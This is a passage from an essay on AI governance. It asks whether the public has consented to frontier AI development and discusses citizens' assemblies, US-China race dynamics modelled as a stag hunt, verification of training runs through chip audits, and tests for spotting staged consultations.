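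People's choice to use products such as ChatGPT is good evidence that they like them, but weak evidence that they accept the risks of later systems. Van de Poel distinguishes risks that individuals bear, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective risks, such as a nuclear meltdown. A person worried about a sunscreen can buy another brand, but cannot avoid a meltdown by using less electricity. The most serious fears about AI, including loss of control and mass unemployment, concern collective risks, and deleting ChatGPT does not reduce a person's exposure to them. This explains how half of Americans can say that AI is good for them while a majority say it is developing too fast.

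Elections are a stronger basis for claiming consent. Van de Poel would accept approval by a democratically legitimate body, and an elected legislature is one. Americans elected a president who refuses to slow AI down and a Congress that could restrict it. A defender of current policy can argue that the public has decided through its representatives.

But Congress has not approved frontier development. It has not acted, and Frazier points out that by June it had not even passed a law to strengthen the government's cybersecurity agencies after the alarm over Claude Mythos. Also, only Americans elect its members, although the risks cross borders. The objection is therefore partly right. Congress could meet much of the demand for consent, at least within the United States, by voting to permit the training of more capable models under stated conditions, and this would not require a new kind of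 assembly.

### Time, lost benefits and lost lives

Consultation may be too slow for AI, because a company could replace its best model before the public reached a decision. The usual reply, which Xiyue makes, is that the public should set limits in advance. Frazier similarly advises legislators to regulate outcomes instead of technical features such as a model's size, because rules about features soon go out of date.

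AI tools might do more to enlarge citizens' panels than to speed them up. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the tools could overcome the limit of tens or hundreds of people that has made these panels less representative. Software can summarise thousands of contributions in minutes, but each participant still needs hours or days to learn about the subject.

Another worry is that asking first would have blocked useful technologies. Austrians did refuse to start a finished nuclear power station. Liebert and Schmidt suggest that Collingridge's criteria, taken strictly, could stop the development of new technologies altogether. Almost any important invention has uncertain effects and becomes hard to remove.

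The best reply is that the public often says yes, or yes with conditions, as Cambridge did. People also tend to forget the opposite error of allowing something harmful. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but it poisoned people, and Kehoe's mistaken limit helped to keep it on sale for decades.

If advanced AI would find medical treatments sooner, a pause would also lead to the deaths of some patients who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a one-year delay postpones discoveries that would save a million lives a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 (1 million ÷ 8 billion). That seems like a small reduction, but nobody can show that a given delay would achieve it, and a delay could even increase the danger if a less careful developer caught up.

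Medicine already accepts a similar trade-off, since regulators require trials of new drugs while patients wait. Those patients are also members of the public, who can argue for speed before a panel or vote for it, so voters should hear about the harm of delay rather than be left out because of it. That harm does affect how the public should be consulted, because it is small if development continues while people deliberate but begins at once if a government stops development first, as Cambridge stopped the riskier experiments.

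### No single public

There is no obvious group of people who should decide a question about AI. Vox quotes the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who was discussing whether to send messages to possible aliens. She asked why her opinion should matter more than that of a six-year-old girl in Namibia who has just as much at stake. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge's theory also doesn't explain how to decide who counts as affected.

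One international body would not necessarily solve the problem. Jasanoff and colleagues' objection to a single agenda-setting commission on genome editing would also apply to the global citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes for AI.

A more modest approach is for several countries to ask their citizens the same question and compare the answers. Agreement across countries would be significant. A country that alone refused to continue development would still be exposed to foreign AI, but most of the world already is, without having been consulted.

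### China and the stag hunt

Opponents of a slowdown mainly argue that rivals would not stop. If Americans voted to pause and Chinese developers carried on, the United States would give up its lead without removing the danger. Landemore and Tang accept that neither country wants to slow down first, but think people misunderstand why.

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. The stag here is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that a country or company can gain by racing.

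In the following table the numbers are only illustrative. Higher is better, and the American result comes first.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States expects China to pace, it does better by pacing too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If it expects China to race, it does better by racing (2 rather than 0). Both countries would prefer to pace together, but if each distrusts the other, both will race.

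The table also shows how much trust they need. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China pacing. On average, pacing is then worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is better only if p is above two thirds.

Trust is even harder to achieve with more players. Suppose ten laboratories face these payoffs and a single one that races would spoil the slowdown for everyone. If each is 95% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that a laboratory's nine rivals all do so is 63% (0.95 to the power of nine). That is below two thirds, so all ten would race.

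Verification reduces the trust required in China. If the United States could detect Chinese racing early and respond, it would lose less by being deceived. Raising its worst result from 0 to 1 lowers the required probability of Chinese restraint from two thirds to one half.

Belfield describes how verification might work. Companies would notify their governments before large training runs, and auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. International inspectors could check that countries were enforcing the rules. New advanced chips are easier to track than many other goods because some steps in making them depend on only one to three companies. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if developers found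 ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across scattered sites.

Landemore and Tang also argue that evaluators hired by the laboratories, who judge by the laboratories' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. They want a global assembly of citizens to help provide a witness that all sides believe. This part of their argument is less convincing. An assembly could make a broken promise embarrassing, probably more so in a democracy than in China, but it would still depend on inspectors to find a hidden data centre.

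The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is worth more than pacing together. If the 3s in the table were 5s, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trust would not be enough then, because a country would race even if it were certain its rival would pace.

Whether governments face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous each thinks racing is. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is d, the expected value of racing alone is 6 − 16d. Pacing together is worth 4, so if the other numbers stay fixed, racing alone is worth less only when d is above 12.5%. A leader who puts the danger at about 19% expects about 3 from racing alone and faces a stag hunt, while one who puts it at about 6% expects about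 5 and faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Landemore and Tang are therefore right only if the leaders of both countries think a lone lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he does not. Unless he or a successor changes that view, an agreement would need penalties as well as reassurance. Belfield proposes barring countries that refuse inspection from importing the most advanced chips. If losing those chips reduced a country's payoff by two points, the payoff from racing alone would fall from 5 to 3 and the game would become a stag hunt again. The threat will weaken as China makes better chips.

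A government could still ask people whether they would support a pause if China joined, and separately whether they would support one if China refused. How much to fear a Chinese lead compared with an AI catastrophe is partly a question of values, and most American voters in a 2023 poll accepted some risk of falling behind. A "yes" to a joint pause would also give negotiators a mandate, and the United States would lose nothing if China turned the offer down.

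### Participation for show

Some critics worry that a government or company can stage a consultation to win approval for something it has already decided, as participants in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate suspected. Genus and Stirling warn that "invited" participation, which the institution itself arranges, tends to reinforce earlier choices instead of questioning them.

In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract plenty of activity without giving participants any influence, unless an institution has committed itself to act. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that take the place of real citizens. Institutions can also ask professionals instead of the public. Jasanoff's *Constitutional Moments in Governing Science and Technology* (2011) finds that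 institutions in the United States increasingly handed debates about values to professional ethicists after a period of wider public participation.

An observer can often tell a staged process from a real one. Van de Poel's conditions suggest several things to check:

- Whether the organisers had already signed contracts or spent most of the money before they asked.
- Whether they promised in advance, in writing, to answer the recommendations and explain any they rejected.
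- Whether participants could change the question and call their own witnesses.
- Whether a named person or body had the power to stop the project, and was willing to use it.
- Whether the final decision differs from the draft in ways that match what participants said.

The most useful test of a public consultation may be to ask its organisers, before the results are in, which answer would change their plans. If they cannot name one, the decision has probably already been made.

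The result alone is poor evidence of whether a consultation was genuine. The Cambridge board approved the research that Harvard wanted, but it could have refused. A staged process can also produce small concessions, such as a new label or an advisory committee. Several consultations by the same organisers are better evidence than one, especially if the organisers have never acted on an unwelcome answer.

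By these tests, a company that asks people what principles its chatbot should follow may be consulting them genuinely, since it has asked a limited question and may well use the answers. It would misuse those answers if it later cited them as evidence that the public wanted it to build more powerful models.
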